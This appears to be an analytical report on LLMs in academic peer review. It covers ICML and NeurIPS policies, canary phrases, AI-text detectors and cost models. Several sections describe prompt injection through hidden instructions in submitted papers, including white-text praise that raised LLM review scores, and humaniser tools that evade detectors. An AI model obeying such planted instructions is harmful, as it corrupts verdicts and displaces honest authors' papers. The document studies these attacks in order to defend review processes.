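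Warning signals can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating supplied by three LLMs from different families. They scored significantly higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations. A conference could use similar signals, but the attacker in the *SafeReview* experiments raised scores from several companies' models at once, and such an attack could raise the ratings enough to produce a green light.

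Giving reviewers more time may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that some studies found people depended more on automation under time pressure, while others found they depended on it less. It also describes measuring over-reliance by counting how often someone's correct first judgement becomes wrong after they see the system's output. Organisers could adapt this by showing some volunteers an AI review of a deliberately manipulated paper and recording how far their scores move.

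Kim and colleagues report that in its 2026 experiment, the EMNLP conference on language processing shows AI reviews only to authors, and only after they have responded to the human reviews. A manipulated AI review can then mislead the author but cannot directly influence the decision.

### How many reviewers break the rules

All of these designs assume that organisers know where an LLM is involved. This assumption fails when a reviewer uses an LLM covertly, either without disclosing it or despite a ban.

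ICML 2026 should have been a favourable case for compliance. ICML assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. ICML's *LLM Policy* lists among its aims meeting reviewers "where they are" in their use of AI, so those who wanted limited help could have it. Even so, many of the 1,486 people who answered the anonymous survey admitted to breaking the rules. Under the ban, 165 of 732 reviewers (22.5%) had used an LLM. Under the limited-use policy, 155 of 425 (36.5%) had done something it forbade:

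| Use under the limited-use policy | Reviewers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Not mentioned |
| Brainstorming feedback or questions | 24.2% | Forbidden |
| Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | Not mentioned |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | Forbidden |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Forbidden |

Reviewers who explained themselves often mentioned their workload, lack of time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. One admitted that the LLM may have influenced them to "change the final judgment".

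The true rates could be higher, because people may hide rule-breaking even in an anonymous survey and the team excluded reviewers whom ICML had already caught. Reviewers with awards for good work were overrepresented, but adjusting for this changed the two figures only slightly, to 23.3% and 35.9%.

Results from a text classifier made by the company Pangram suggest much wider use. Kim and colleagues ran it on a sample of reviews and estimated that 52.2% were human-written for papers under the ban, compared with 37.0% for papers under the limited-use policy. The first figure implies that nearly half the reviews under the ban contained AI text, about twice the share of reviewers who admitted using an LLM. Some reviewers may not have counted light editing as use, and the ban exempted spelling and grammar checkers, some of which may now contain an LLM.

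The most widely reported estimate comes from ICLR 2026, where Pangram labelled 21% of the reviews fully AI-generated. This figure doesn't measure rule-breaking, because ICLR let reviewers use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. It probably also overstates how many reviews an LLM wrote unaided. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had LLMs expand the main points of human reviews into full text. Pangram labelled more than 90% of the results as AI-generated and few as mixed.

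A conference that bans LLMs is therefore still exposed to attacks on them. If 22.5% of reviewers use an LLM, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of a paper's four reviewers uses one is 64% (1 − 0.775⁴). The chance that a reviewer uploads the paper to an LLM is lower, since some reviewers use one only to polish their own text.

### Catching covert use with canary phrases

A canary phrase is a rare phrase that organisers hide in a paper so that it turns up in a review if the reviewer gave the paper to an LLM. ICML adapted the method from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. It worked like this:

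1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of about 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion.
3. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling an LLM to include both phrases in its review.
4. Software searched each finished review for the two phrases belonging to that paper.
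5. A person read every flagged review to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer who had found the instruction and mentioned it.

ICML puts the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban at about 1 in 10,000. A rough calculation shows why it is so small. If a review happens to contain m phrases from a dictionary of N, the chance that they include the paper's pair is

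m(m − 1) / (N(N − 1))

With N = 170,000 and m = 8, this is about 2 in a billion. Even if all 53,000 reviews contained eight dictionary phrases by accident, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 10,000.

This calculation requires no assumption about how people write, because the organisers supply the randomness. Rao and colleagues contrast this with looking for words that LLMs favour. Such words may be rare in past reviews on average, but a reviewer who naturally uses them would be accused every time. Reviewers' habits also change as they read more AI text.

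ICML's check flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them. Its *Peer-review Ethics* allows this regardless of a paper's merit, so co-authors who had done nothing wrong also lost their submissions. Penalties this severe require a very low rate of false accusations.

The method misses most covert use. ICML says it catches only some of the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gives the PDF to an LLM and copies its answer. A reviewer who pastes in the text without the hidden instruction, rewrites the answer or asks only for help with a proof will usually avoid detection. ICML's tests found that most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, so the method also missed some careless reviewers.

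The survey allows a rough estimate of how many reviewers broke the ban. About 11,000 reviewers worked under it, and the 506 who were caught made up about 4.6% of them. If 22.5% of the others also used an LLM, about 26% did in total, and the canaries caught roughly one in six of those. Many of the rest may only have polished their writing, which a canary can't detect.

Canaries may also stop working as models improve. Rao and colleagues got LLMs to insert a made-up citation in 98.6% of reviews on average, and over 94% of the marked reviews kept it after another LLM paraphrased them. However, developers have since replaced the models used in the study. A model trained to ignore instructions planted in documents might also ignore those planted by the organisers. Several respondents to the ICML survey praised the method but considered it "already obsolete".

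### Why style detectors are riskier

AI-text detectors look for patterns in the writing and need no hidden instruction, so they can find AI use that a canary would miss. But they also wrongly flag some honest reviewers' work as AI-written. An error rate of 1% over 53,000 human-written reviews would produce 530 false accusations.

Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. Of these, 3,499 were written by humans in 2017 or earlier, before reviewers had capable chatbots. LLMs wrote or polished the rest, with varying amounts of human input. The table gives results for the harder part of the test, which used more recent models and more varied prompts. The last column shows results for the human reviews.

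| Detector | Fully AI-written reviews caught (basic prompt) | Human reviews polished by an LLM, flagged as AI | Human reviews flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The 1% figure is GPTZero's, and Pangram did much better. Pangram's maker reports about one error in 10,000 human-written texts, which would mean about five false accusations in 53,000. However, Pangram may have been trained on these old reviews, and even with no errors on 3,499 reviews, its true error rate could be nearly 0.1%, which would mean about 45 false accusations.

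Polished reviews cause more trouble, because many conferences allow polishing. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate would produce 2,250 wrongful accusations at a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025 if all its reviews were polished. The risk also depends on which chatbot the reviewer uses. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Saha and colleagues conclude that organisers can't currently enforce a rule that permits only polishing.

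A total ban is somewhat easier to enforce, since any sign of AI text then counts against the reviewer. But Pangram classed 74.7% of the LLM-polished reviews as human-written, so most of these minor violations would go unnoticed. This also suggests that an LLM had edited some of the 52.2% of ICML reviews that Pangram classed as human-written.

Reviewers can also disguise AI text with a paraphrasing service known as a humaniser. On an easier set of reviews, using a humaniser reduced the share of fully AI-written reviews that Pangram labelled as AI from 100% to 44.6%, though Pangram labelled another 48.2% as mixed. GPTZero still flagged 86.7%, but it also flagged 65.6% of human reviews that had been polished by an LLM and then humanised. An honest reviewer who humanised a polished review for fear of a false accusation could therefore cause one.

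Longer texts give a detector more evidence. In 2026, NeurIPS used Pangram to reject 178 submissions to its position paper track and asked for evidence that people had done substantial work on another 123. Saha and colleagues point out that Pangram judges a paper passage by passage. If each of ten polished passages had an independent 3% chance of a false flag, the chance that at least half would be falsely flagged is about five in a million. The real risk may be higher, because one author's style could trigger the same error throughout a paper. A detector can be used to estimate how common AI text is, but a flag on a single short review is too weak as evidence to justify a penalty.

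### The dispute over NeurIPS's hidden prompts

Like ICML before it, NeurIPS hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, and some of those reviewers objected publicly around the start of July 2026. The NeurIPS handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) forbids reviewers to use any LLM except one that the conference supplies, and they may use that one only on papers where it is specifically allowed. The main reason is confidentiality, since authors trust that their unpublished work will stay among the people responsible for reviewing it.

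Sören Auer, a computer scientist, had at first rejected a paper because he blamed its authors for the hidden text. He argued that using the trap meant presuming bad faith and treating reviewers "as suspects". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that the trap was a "poor mechanism" that left the larger problems of peer review unsolved. She had found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own paper.

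Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and a co-author of the study by Rao and colleagues, defended the approach. He reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews without any effort. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss the prompts in detail because that would make them less effective. It told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers.

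Auer's experience is the strongest argument against how NeurIPS checked reviewers, because his mistake could have denied innocent authors a fair review. Telling reviewers in advance that the organisers may mark the files would reduce that risk. It would also warn some rule-breakers, but ICML still caught 506 people even though its method was public for almost the whole review period. The objection to checking at all is weaker, because reviewers had accepted the rule and authors have a legitimate interest in knowing that someone enforces it.

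The choice of phrases also affects the risk of false accusations. The Transmitter's examples include "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. Rao and colleagues tested a similar marker, an ordinary opening phrase built from short word lists, with 1,200 possible versions. If every reviewer naturally began in this style, chance could produce about 44 matches in 53,000 reviews. NeurIPS may combine several phrases or draw them at random, but if it doesn't, it can't claim the protection against false accusations that ICML's method provides.

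### What different publishers allow

Rules on AI use vary widely. Most of the table comes from a comparison by Kim and colleagues. The entry for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, comes from Rao and colleagues.

| Organisation | What a reviewer may use an LLM for | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| NIH grant reviews (2023 rule) | Nothing | – |
| CVPR and ECCV 2026 (computer vision) | Nothing | – |
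| CHI and other conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery | Improving wording | No paper content may go into an LLM |
| *Nature* | Improving wording | No paper content in "unsecured or public AI tools" |
| ACL Rolling Review (language processing) | Wording, background and help with checking proofs | The reviewer's own judgement |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Help from the conference's own LLM | Only on certain papers |
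| ICLR and COLM 2026 (machine learning and language models) | No particular use ruled out | Disclosure of any use |

Even specialists read these rules differently. Saha and colleagues list ICLR 2026 and ACL Rolling Review among the venues that permit only polishing, while Kim and colleagues describe both as more permissive. Busy reviewers are understandably unsure what the rules allow.

Respondents to the ICML survey disagreed about what to do if organisers can't enforce limits on particular uses. Some favoured a total ban, because any permitted use tends to expand. Others thought that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", and wanted conferences to allow LLMs and judge reviewers on the quality of their reviews. The ICML evidence gives more support to the second view, since it shows that a ban reduced LLM use but left a great deal of it. However,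 judging quality can miss manipulation, because a manipulated chatbot can still write a fluent and detailed review.

Organisers who supply an approved LLM can check both the model and how reviewers use it. In its 2026 experiment, NeurIPS assigns participating reviewers to work unaided, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and structured guidance. It records all their prompts and the model's responses. Such records could show organisers whether a reviewer had asked for a verdict. Organisers could also test the model for resistance to hidden text before anyone used it. The NeurIPS handbook warns reviewers that authors may have adjusted their wording to suit an LLM, partly to protect authors who wrote for people. Reviewers could still use another LLM in private, but those who only want help would have less reason to if they had an approved one.

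## Weighing efficiency against integrity

Neither technical defences nor human checks stop every attack, so organisers have to decide whether the time an LLM judge saves justifies the risk of corrupted verdicts. A simple first step is to express both in dollars per paper.

### Expected gain and expected loss

The gain per paper is the number of expert hours saved (h) times the value of an hour (w). The expected loss per paper is

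q × a × (1 − d) × r × H

where q is the share of authors who attack and H is the harm of a wrong verdict. As before, a is the attack success rate, d the chance of detection and r reliance. The first four factors multiply to give the share of papers whose verdicts are corrupt. The judge pays for itself if that share is below hw / H.

Suppose an LLM judge saves 3 hours per paper, an hour is worth $60, and a wrong verdict does $20,000 of harm. The gain is $180 per paper, so using the judge breaks even when attackers corrupt 180 / 20,000 = 0.9% of verdicts.

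| Assumed figures | Few attackers | Many attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who attack | 2% | 10% |
| Attacks that succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks that nobody detects | 80% | 80% |
| Reliance | 50% | 50% |
| Verdicts corrupted | 0.4% | 2% |
| Expected loss per paper | $80 | $400 |
| Gain minus loss | +$100 | −$220 |

The answer reverses when 4.5% of authors attack. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026. At a conference of that size, attackers would corrupt about 123 verdicts in the first case and 614 in the second.

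Using a stronger model as the judge would reduce corrupted verdicts as much as having more honest authors would. The 50% success rate is appropriate for a cheap chatbot, but researchers have measured much lower rates for some recent models. At a 3% success rate, attackers would corrupt only 0.12% of verdicts even if 10% of authors attempted an attack.

The other inputs are harder to measure. Nobody knows how many authors attempt attacks, since searches find only the careless ones. The value of a reviewer's hour is also a guess, because journals seldom pay reviewers. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) point out in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* that journals therefore can't raise wages, the usual way to recruit more labour when it runs short. The harm is the least certain input, because a wrongly accepted paper on a minor algorithm may waste a few readers' time,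 while one on a drug could hurt patients.

The calculation also leaves out the mistakes that human reviewers would have made. If an LLM judge made honest errors on one more paper in 100 than people do, the extra harm would be $200 per paper, which is more than the time saved is worth. If it made honest errors on one fewer paper in 100, attackers could corrupt 1.9% of its verdicts and it would still break even. Organisers who worry only about attacks may miss the larger effect. A corrupted verdict is somewhat worse than an honest error, though, because it also rewards cheating.

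### Who loses the place

Conferences have a limited number of places, so an undeserved acceptance usually displaces another paper. Estimates of the harm from a wrong verdict should count both the paper wrongly accepted and the one displaced.

In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) hid favourable comments in tiny white text in papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The average rating of the LLM reviews rose from 5.34 to 7.99 out of 10, as measured by a second model they had trained to turn reviews into ratings. They then simulated replacing a random 5% of the conference's human reviews with manipulated LLM reviews, and 12% of the papers in the top 30% fell out of that group.

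Replacing 5% of reviews affects more than 5% of papers because each paper has several reviews. With four per paper, it affects 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of them. The 12% that dropped out make up 3.6% of all submissions, four times the break-even rate in the example.

These figures no longer measure how well attacks work, since developers have replaced the models of 2024. Some of the papers would also have moved in the rankings with unmanipulated LLM reviews, although Ye and colleagues found that those shifts were smaller. The displacement doesn't depend on the model, because any method that raises some papers' scores will push others below the cutoff, and their authors may never learn why.

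### Attacks grow with reliance

The simple sum assumes a fixed share of attackers. In practice, authors have little reason to manipulate a judge that has no influence on decisions, and more reason as its influence grows.

Suppose that the hours saved and the share of attackers both rise in proportion to reliance. Replacing human reviewers completely would save six hours per paper, based on three reviews at the two hours each that Arbuzov and colleagues assume. The other figures stay as in the example, so that the net gain at 50% reliance is the same as before. The gain then grows with r but the loss grows with r²:

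- Few attackers: 360r − 320r²
- Many attackers: 360r − 1,600r²

| Reliance | Net gain per paper, few attackers | Net gain per paper, many attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $33 | $20 |
| 25% | $70 | −$10 |
| 50% | $100 | −$220 |
| 75% | $90 | −$630 |
| 100% | $40 | −$1,240 |

With few attackers, the best level of reliance is about 56%. With many, it is about 11%, and the judge is worth only $20 per paper. A conference that finds few attacks while its LLM judge has little influence should not assume that attacks will stay rare once the judge has more influence.

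The change could also be sudden. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model authors and reviewers as two groups that copy whatever pays best. Authors either write to win acceptance or pursue uncertain, exploratory research. Reviewers either check papers carefully or rely on cheap signs of quality. If y is the share of cheap reviews and x is the share of authors who write for acceptance, the extra payoffs from writing for acceptance and from reviewing cheaply are

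D_authors = α + βy and D_reviewers = γ + κx

When most reviews are careful, α is negative and exploratory work has the higher payoff. As low-effort reviewing spreads, β raises the payoff from writing for acceptance, which exceeds the payoff from exploration once y is above −α/β. For instance, if α is −1 and β is 4, the threshold is 25%. More papers written for acceptance also increase reviewers' workload, which makes low-effort reviewing more attractive to them.

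If both groups have such a threshold, the community can settle into either of two stable states, one with careful reviews and exploratory research and the other with neither. Once the community is in the second state, partial reform may fail because nobody gains by changing alone. Liu and colleagues find that careful audits and rewards for good reviewing can reverse the process, and that even temporary support can have a lasting effect if enough people change their behavior. They chose their numbers for illustration, so the model shows that a community could get stuck in the second state, but not that any conference is close to doing so.

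Bergstrom and Gross describe a related feedback loop that could use up the hours saved. In their model, an author submits to a top journal if the value of acceptance times its probability exceeds the cost of submitting. If acceptance is worth five times the cost, authors with at least a 20% chance will submit. At ten times the cost, a 10% chance is enough. Less accurate reviewing gives weak papers better odds, so authors submit more of them. Editors must then give their reviewers more work or recruit less qualified ones, and accuracy falls again.

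An LLM judge that authors can easily fool would drive this loop, and reviewing the extra papers would take up some of the three hours saved per paper. A more accurate judge would slow the loop, because authors would have less reason to submit weak papers.

### What would deter an author

If detection cancels the acceptance as well as bringing a penalty, a self-interested author gains by attacking when

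a × r × (1 − d) × V > d × L

where V is again the value of acceptance and L the loss from the penalty. This assumes that the paper would otherwise fail and that an LLM is certain to read it. With 50% success and 50% reliance, as in the example, the penalty needed depends heavily on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the value of acceptance |
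|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 |
| 10% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

Rejecting only the offending paper would not deter an author who expected a rejection anyway. ICML can reject all of an author's submissions and share the author's name with other venues, which is a stronger deterrent. ICML also forbids attempted attacks, whether or not they work. ICLR treats a hidden instruction as collusion if it results in a positive LLM review. If organisers punished only attacks that worked, a 50% success rate would halve the expected penalty.

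Rewriting a paper to please an LLM judge usually carries no penalty, so it is worthwhile whenever the expected benefit outweighs the small effort involved. Ye and colleagues describe another tactic that breaks no rule. Some conferences encourage authors to disclose their papers' limitations, and an author can disclose trivial ones. The LLM reviews matched the disclosed limitations 4.5 times as closely as the human reviews did, so a list that appears candid could steer an LLM's review away from worse problems.

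Permitted tactics can reverse the decision even when few authors cheat. Suppose that 30% of authors rewrite their papers to suit the LLM judge, that 5% of those papers get a wrong favourable verdict from the LLM as a result, and that reliance is 50%. Rewriting would then corrupt 0.75% of final verdicts. Adding the 0.4% from hidden instructions brings the total to 1.15%, and the expected loss of $230 exceeds the $180 saved. Tougher penalties for hidden text would not reduce the 0.75% caused by rewriting.

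### When every verdict depends on one model

The expected loss is an average, so it does not show how errors cluster. If attackers independently corrupt 0.4% of verdicts at a conference with 10,000 papers and 2,500 places, there will usually be between 28 and 52 corrupted decisions a year. The average would also be 0.4% if each year carried a 2% chance that a working trick would spread among authors and corrupt 20% of verdicts. But in a year when that happened, 2,000 verdicts would be corrupted and the programme would be unreliable.

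Human errors are more independent than those of LLMs, as Mueller's panels showed, but they are not fully independent. People can also coordinate deliberately. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) links organised fraud by reviewers to anonymous online systems, which removed the social consequences that had restrained it. But colluding reviewers have to get assigned to each paper they want to influence, whereas a phrase that fools an LLM can work on every paper if that LLM is the only judge.

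Sharing a model can lower quality even without an attack. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each hire one person, with the second choosing from whoever is left. Each firm can use a shared algorithm or its own. The shared algorithm can be more accurate, so that each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet the two hires are better on average if both firms use their own, because two independent evaluations provide more information than one used twice. Similarly, two conferences that adopt the same accurate model could make worse selections overall than if each used its own.

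Buying from a different supplier may not restore independence, because both suppliers' reviewing products could run on the same company's model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises evidence that systems built on the same pre-trained components tend to exclude the same people.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the strongest defence of a shared algorithm. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one, and a shared algorithm changes only who they are. This is a reply to critics who fear that a shared algorithm would shut some people out of every job. The same reasoning applies to papers competing for a fixed number of places. A single algorithm also makes bias easier to find and correct, since one ranking determines every outcome.

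They reach a mixed conclusion on gaming. A single judge gives everyone the same target, but with several judges an author can pick one and write for it. They suggest averaging the scores of many algorithmic judges, because gaming raises one judge's score a lot, while real improvement raises every judge's score a little. For example, if a trick adds 1.2 points with one judge out of four and an experiment adds 0.5 points with every judge, the trick raises the average by 0.3 and the experiment raises it by 0.5, so the author gains more by running the experiment.

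Combining judges is a weaker remedy when the judges are LLMs, because a trick that works on one can also work on others. Even if an author had practised on only one of four judges, gains of the size that Yang and colleagues measured in their rewriting tests would raise the average score across all four by about 1.0, twice the increase in the experiment. Combining judges helps only if they fail in different ways, which organisers would have to test.

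### Three ways of deciding

People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about what should settle the matter.

| Way of deciding | Rule | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Use an LLM judge if it saves more than it loses | The savings and the harm go to different people |
| Minimum conditions | Refuse a judge that fails a set standard, whatever it saves | Human reviewing might fail the same standard |
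| Claim to human judgement | An accountable person must judge every paper | Many researchers don't insist on this, and a ban doesn't guarantee it |

Calculating expected cost is useful because it forces organisers to state their assumptions. In the example with few attackers, a conference the size of NeurIPS 2026 would have a net gain of about $3 million. Thousands of reviewers would each save a few hours, while roughly 120 authors would lose their places to cheats. Reviewers and authors are largely the same people, which weakens the objection that one group benefits at another's expense, but saving one researcher a few hours does not compensate another for a lost year.

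Minimum conditions protect those authors. Baumann and colleagues propose two, diversity of opinion and resistance to gaming, and saving time cannot make up for failing either. These conditions also work when nobody knows what share of authors will try to game the judge, because organisers can still test whether rewriting a paper sways it.

Peer review as it exists would not pass a strict test either. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues argue in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that any AI tool should be compared with the documented performance of human reviewers, not with an ideal. In one experiment they cite, reviewers found an average of two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript, and 16% found none. When reviewers at a computer science conference could see who had written each paper, the odds that they would recommend acceptance were 1.63 times as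 high for famous authors. Holding AI tools to a standard that no human panel could meet would only shield the current system from comparison.

The objection is sound, but it is a reason to improve the conditions rather than abandon them. Organisers could require that an LLM judge miss no more planted flaws than human reviewers do, and that rewriting a submission raise the LLM's scores no more than it raises theirs. They would also need a separate limit on the same error recurring across many reviews, a risk that a single referee does not pose.

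The argument that authors are owed human judgement does not depend on how accurate the verdict is. Kim and colleagues asked reviewers and area chairs at ICML 2026 why they had not used an LLM. Of those who explained, 11.8% of reviewers and 22.0% of area chairs said that peer review should be left to people however capable LLMs become. One wrote that "peer review is the responsibility of peers, and not machines". AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, similarly forbids reviewers to delegate their judgement or critique to an LLM.

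Some reviewers now ask the same of authors. Hullman and Siddiq (2026), in *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, invite reviewers to decline papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They argue that reviewers volunteer their judgement on the assumption that authors have exercised their own. They accept that AI-generated prose is an imperfect sign that authors haven't done so, and they want conferences to find better signs.

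Most researchers in the ICML survey took a more permissive view. Kim and colleagues asked 1,457 people whether ICML should consider testing clearly labelled LLM reviews alongside human ones:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, for authors who choose it | 31.7% |
| Yes, for all submissions | 22.2% |
| No | 29.9% |
| Unsure | 16.1% |

Of the respondents, 53.9% supported some form of trial, but the question was about an additional review, so the answers don't show support for replacing a human one. Respondents were much less willing to let reviewers use LLMs to judge originality and significance than to polish text or understand a paper. They were also more engaged than the average reviewer, so the whole community may think differently.

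A majority can't decide what each author is owed, but organisers can let authors choose whether LLMs may be used to review their papers. ICML did this, and about two thirds of its reviewers either preferred the LLM-free policy or accepted either one, which was enough to meet authors' demand for LLM-free review. The scheme's weakness was that many reviewers broke the ban.

These methods can be used in sequence. Conditions can first rule out judges that are too easy to game, and expected cost can then help choose among the rest. Authors who want a human verdict can opt out, but opting out must carry no penalty, or they will have little real choice.

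### Official use compared with covert use

A conference that refuses to run an LLM judge will still receive reviews written with chatbots. The fair comparison is therefore between an official, hardened judge and reviewers' covert use of whatever chatbots they choose.

The next table compares them, again with assumed figures. Under the ban, a reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot in 30% of cases, and that one review has a reliance of only 25%. Hidden instructions succeed 80% of the time on the chatbot and 3% on the official judge. As before, 2% of authors hide instructions, and 30% rewrite their papers, which succeeds 5% of the time.

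| Share of verdicts corrupted | Covert use under a ban | Official hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| By hidden instructions | 2% × 30% × 80% × 90% undetected × 25% = 0.11% | 2% × 3% × 80% undetected × 50% = 0.02% |
| By rewriting | 30% × 30% × 5% × 25% = 0.11% | 30% × 5% × 50% = 0.75% |
| Total | 0.22% | 0.77% |

Official use reduces the damage from hidden instructions by more than three quarters, even though the judge reads every paper. But it makes rewriting nearly seven times as harmful, because authors know the judge will read their work and its opinion will count. Hardening the judge against hidden text is therefore not enough on its own to justify official use.

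The official judge saves $180 per paper but loses about $111 more than covert use does, which leaves a thin margin. Covert users already save time, and 76.3% of the ICML reviewers who used an LLM said it had reduced the time they spent. If the official judge saved only two hours more than covert use, the net benefit would fall to $9. If reviewers also kept using chatbots in secret, the corrupted verdicts from both sources would add up to a net loss of $35.

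Organisers can improve these odds by relying less on the LLM. Ahead of its 2026 meeting, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors optional LLM feedback that it did not share with its committee. Because the committee did not rely on this feedback at all, an author who fooled the system could spoil only their own feedback. This approach does not directly save reviewers time, but it may help authors correct errors before review.

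Many respondents to the ICML survey wanted an approved LLM for reviewers. Providing one could also replace some covert use without giving the LLM a vote on which papers to accept.

### Cutting the load instead

Conferences can also save reviewers' time by receiving fewer papers, or by reading most of them less closely. STOC has chosen to seek fewer submissions for its 2027 meeting. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers fear a flood of submissions, more mediocre work and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions.

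STOC's *Call for Papers* sets out the new rules:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors are named, must be human and take full responsibility for the paper.
- Every submission must also be posted publicly in an identical version.
- Authors must record a 20–30 minute video explaining the work.
- Authors may use LLMs but must disclose any substantial use.
- Reviewers may use LLMs if the authors consent, but remain responsible for their reviews.

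Several of these rules also make manipulation harder. An author can't send the committee a file with hidden text and post a clean one, because the versions must match. Anyone can search the public file, now or years later, which makes detection more likely, and the author's name is on it, which makes the consequences of being caught worse.

The video works differently, by making submission more burdensome, which in Bergstrom and Gross's model discourages authors with little chance of success. Making a video takes an afternoon or so for an author who understands the proof, and much more work for one who doesn't. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and forbid an AI-generated presentation. Reviewers need not watch, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. An author could still read out a script written by an LLM, and reviewers can't ask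 follow-up questions.

Naming authors also introduces bias. Human reviewers favour famous names, and Ye and colleagues found that LLM reviewers did too. STOC has accepted this known bias in return for accountability, and newcomers are the most likely to be harmed by it.

Despite the limits, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice the 800 or so in each of the two previous years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 its organisers thought reasonable to expect. There might have been even more without the rules, and STOC treats papers without a video as withdrawn. STOC calls the rules experiments, and other conferences are still deciding. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026), open until 4 January 2027, asks researchers how another theory conference should change its reviewing.

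Simulations suggest that caps rarely save much reviewing time. Arbuzov and colleagues built a model of NeurIPS and matched it to two experiments in which separate committees had reviewed the same papers. In this model, ICLR's 2027 rule for new authors saved about 4% of reviewing hours. Authors who had entered in the latest cycle led 76% of the blocked papers, though they made up 29% of authors. A limit of two papers per lead author, much stricter than STOC's limit of five, saved 24% of reviewing hours but kept about 6% of the best papers from being submitted.

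Changing how closely reviewers read each paper saved far more. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated their staged design with an AI check that turns back 20% of papers and a ranking of summaries that leaves 30% of the original papers for full review. The design takes 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of 6, and the simulated conference accepts 95.5% of papers in the top 3–10%, compared with 74% now. The result depends on the untested assumption that people can judge a summary about as well as reviewers now judge a paper. Most rejected authors would also receive no written review, and authors would rank their own competitors.

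Without the AI check, the same design takes 3.8 hours and selects papers about as well. The redesign alone therefore saves 2.2 hours per paper, worth $132 at the assumed $60 an hour. The AI check saves only another 0.4 hours, worth $24. An organiser who credits the LLM with the whole saving would accept far more risk than the 0.4 hours it saves would justify.

An attack on such a check would also do less harm than an attack on a final verdict. An author who fooled it would gain only a place in the ranking and would waste two hours of other people's reading, or eight if the paper also got full reviews. At $60 an hour, that is at most $480, compared with $20,000 for a corrupted final verdict, so the check would break even with 5% of its decisions corrupted. Errors it made without being attacked would matter more, because no human would read a sound paper that it turned back.

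## Which evaluation tasks can be handed over, under which threats

An LLM can help with an evaluation without deciding the verdict, for example by looking up references, pointing to a suspicious equation, commenting on a reviewer's draft or summarising a paper for an editor. Whether organisers can safely hand over a task depends mostly on how easily a person can check the output and how much it affects the verdict. Anyone can confirm within a minute that a cited paper exists, and one missing reference rarely leads to rejection. Checking a score for significance takes nearly as much work as producing it, and the score may decide the outcome.

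### Reported errors and missing criticism

A reviewer can check an error that an LLM reports, and loses a few minutes if the report is false, but an omitted criticism gives the reviewer nothing to check. A short list of faults looks the same whether the paper is sound, the model missed something, or hidden text in the paper suppressed criticism.

Organisers can limit the harm by treating the model's silence as no evidence at all. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds a particular flaw with probability m, and the model finds it with probability t. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

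1 − (1 − m)(1 − t)

In the experiment that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite, reviewers found a quarter of the planted weaknesses, while AAAI's system found 64% of the errors planted in its own test. The two tests used different papers and errors, but as an illustration, m = 0.25 and t = 0.64 give a 73% chance of detection. An author who blinds the model completely reduces t to zero, and the chance falls back to the reviewers' own 25%. If reviewers have come to rely on the model and m has dropped to 0.15, the attack leaves the conference worse off than if it had never used one.

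A model can therefore safely add concerns, provided that nobody reads a paper less carefully because the model raised none. This condition can't protect a score, because a high score implies that the model found nothing seriously wrong, and anyone who uses the score relies on that.

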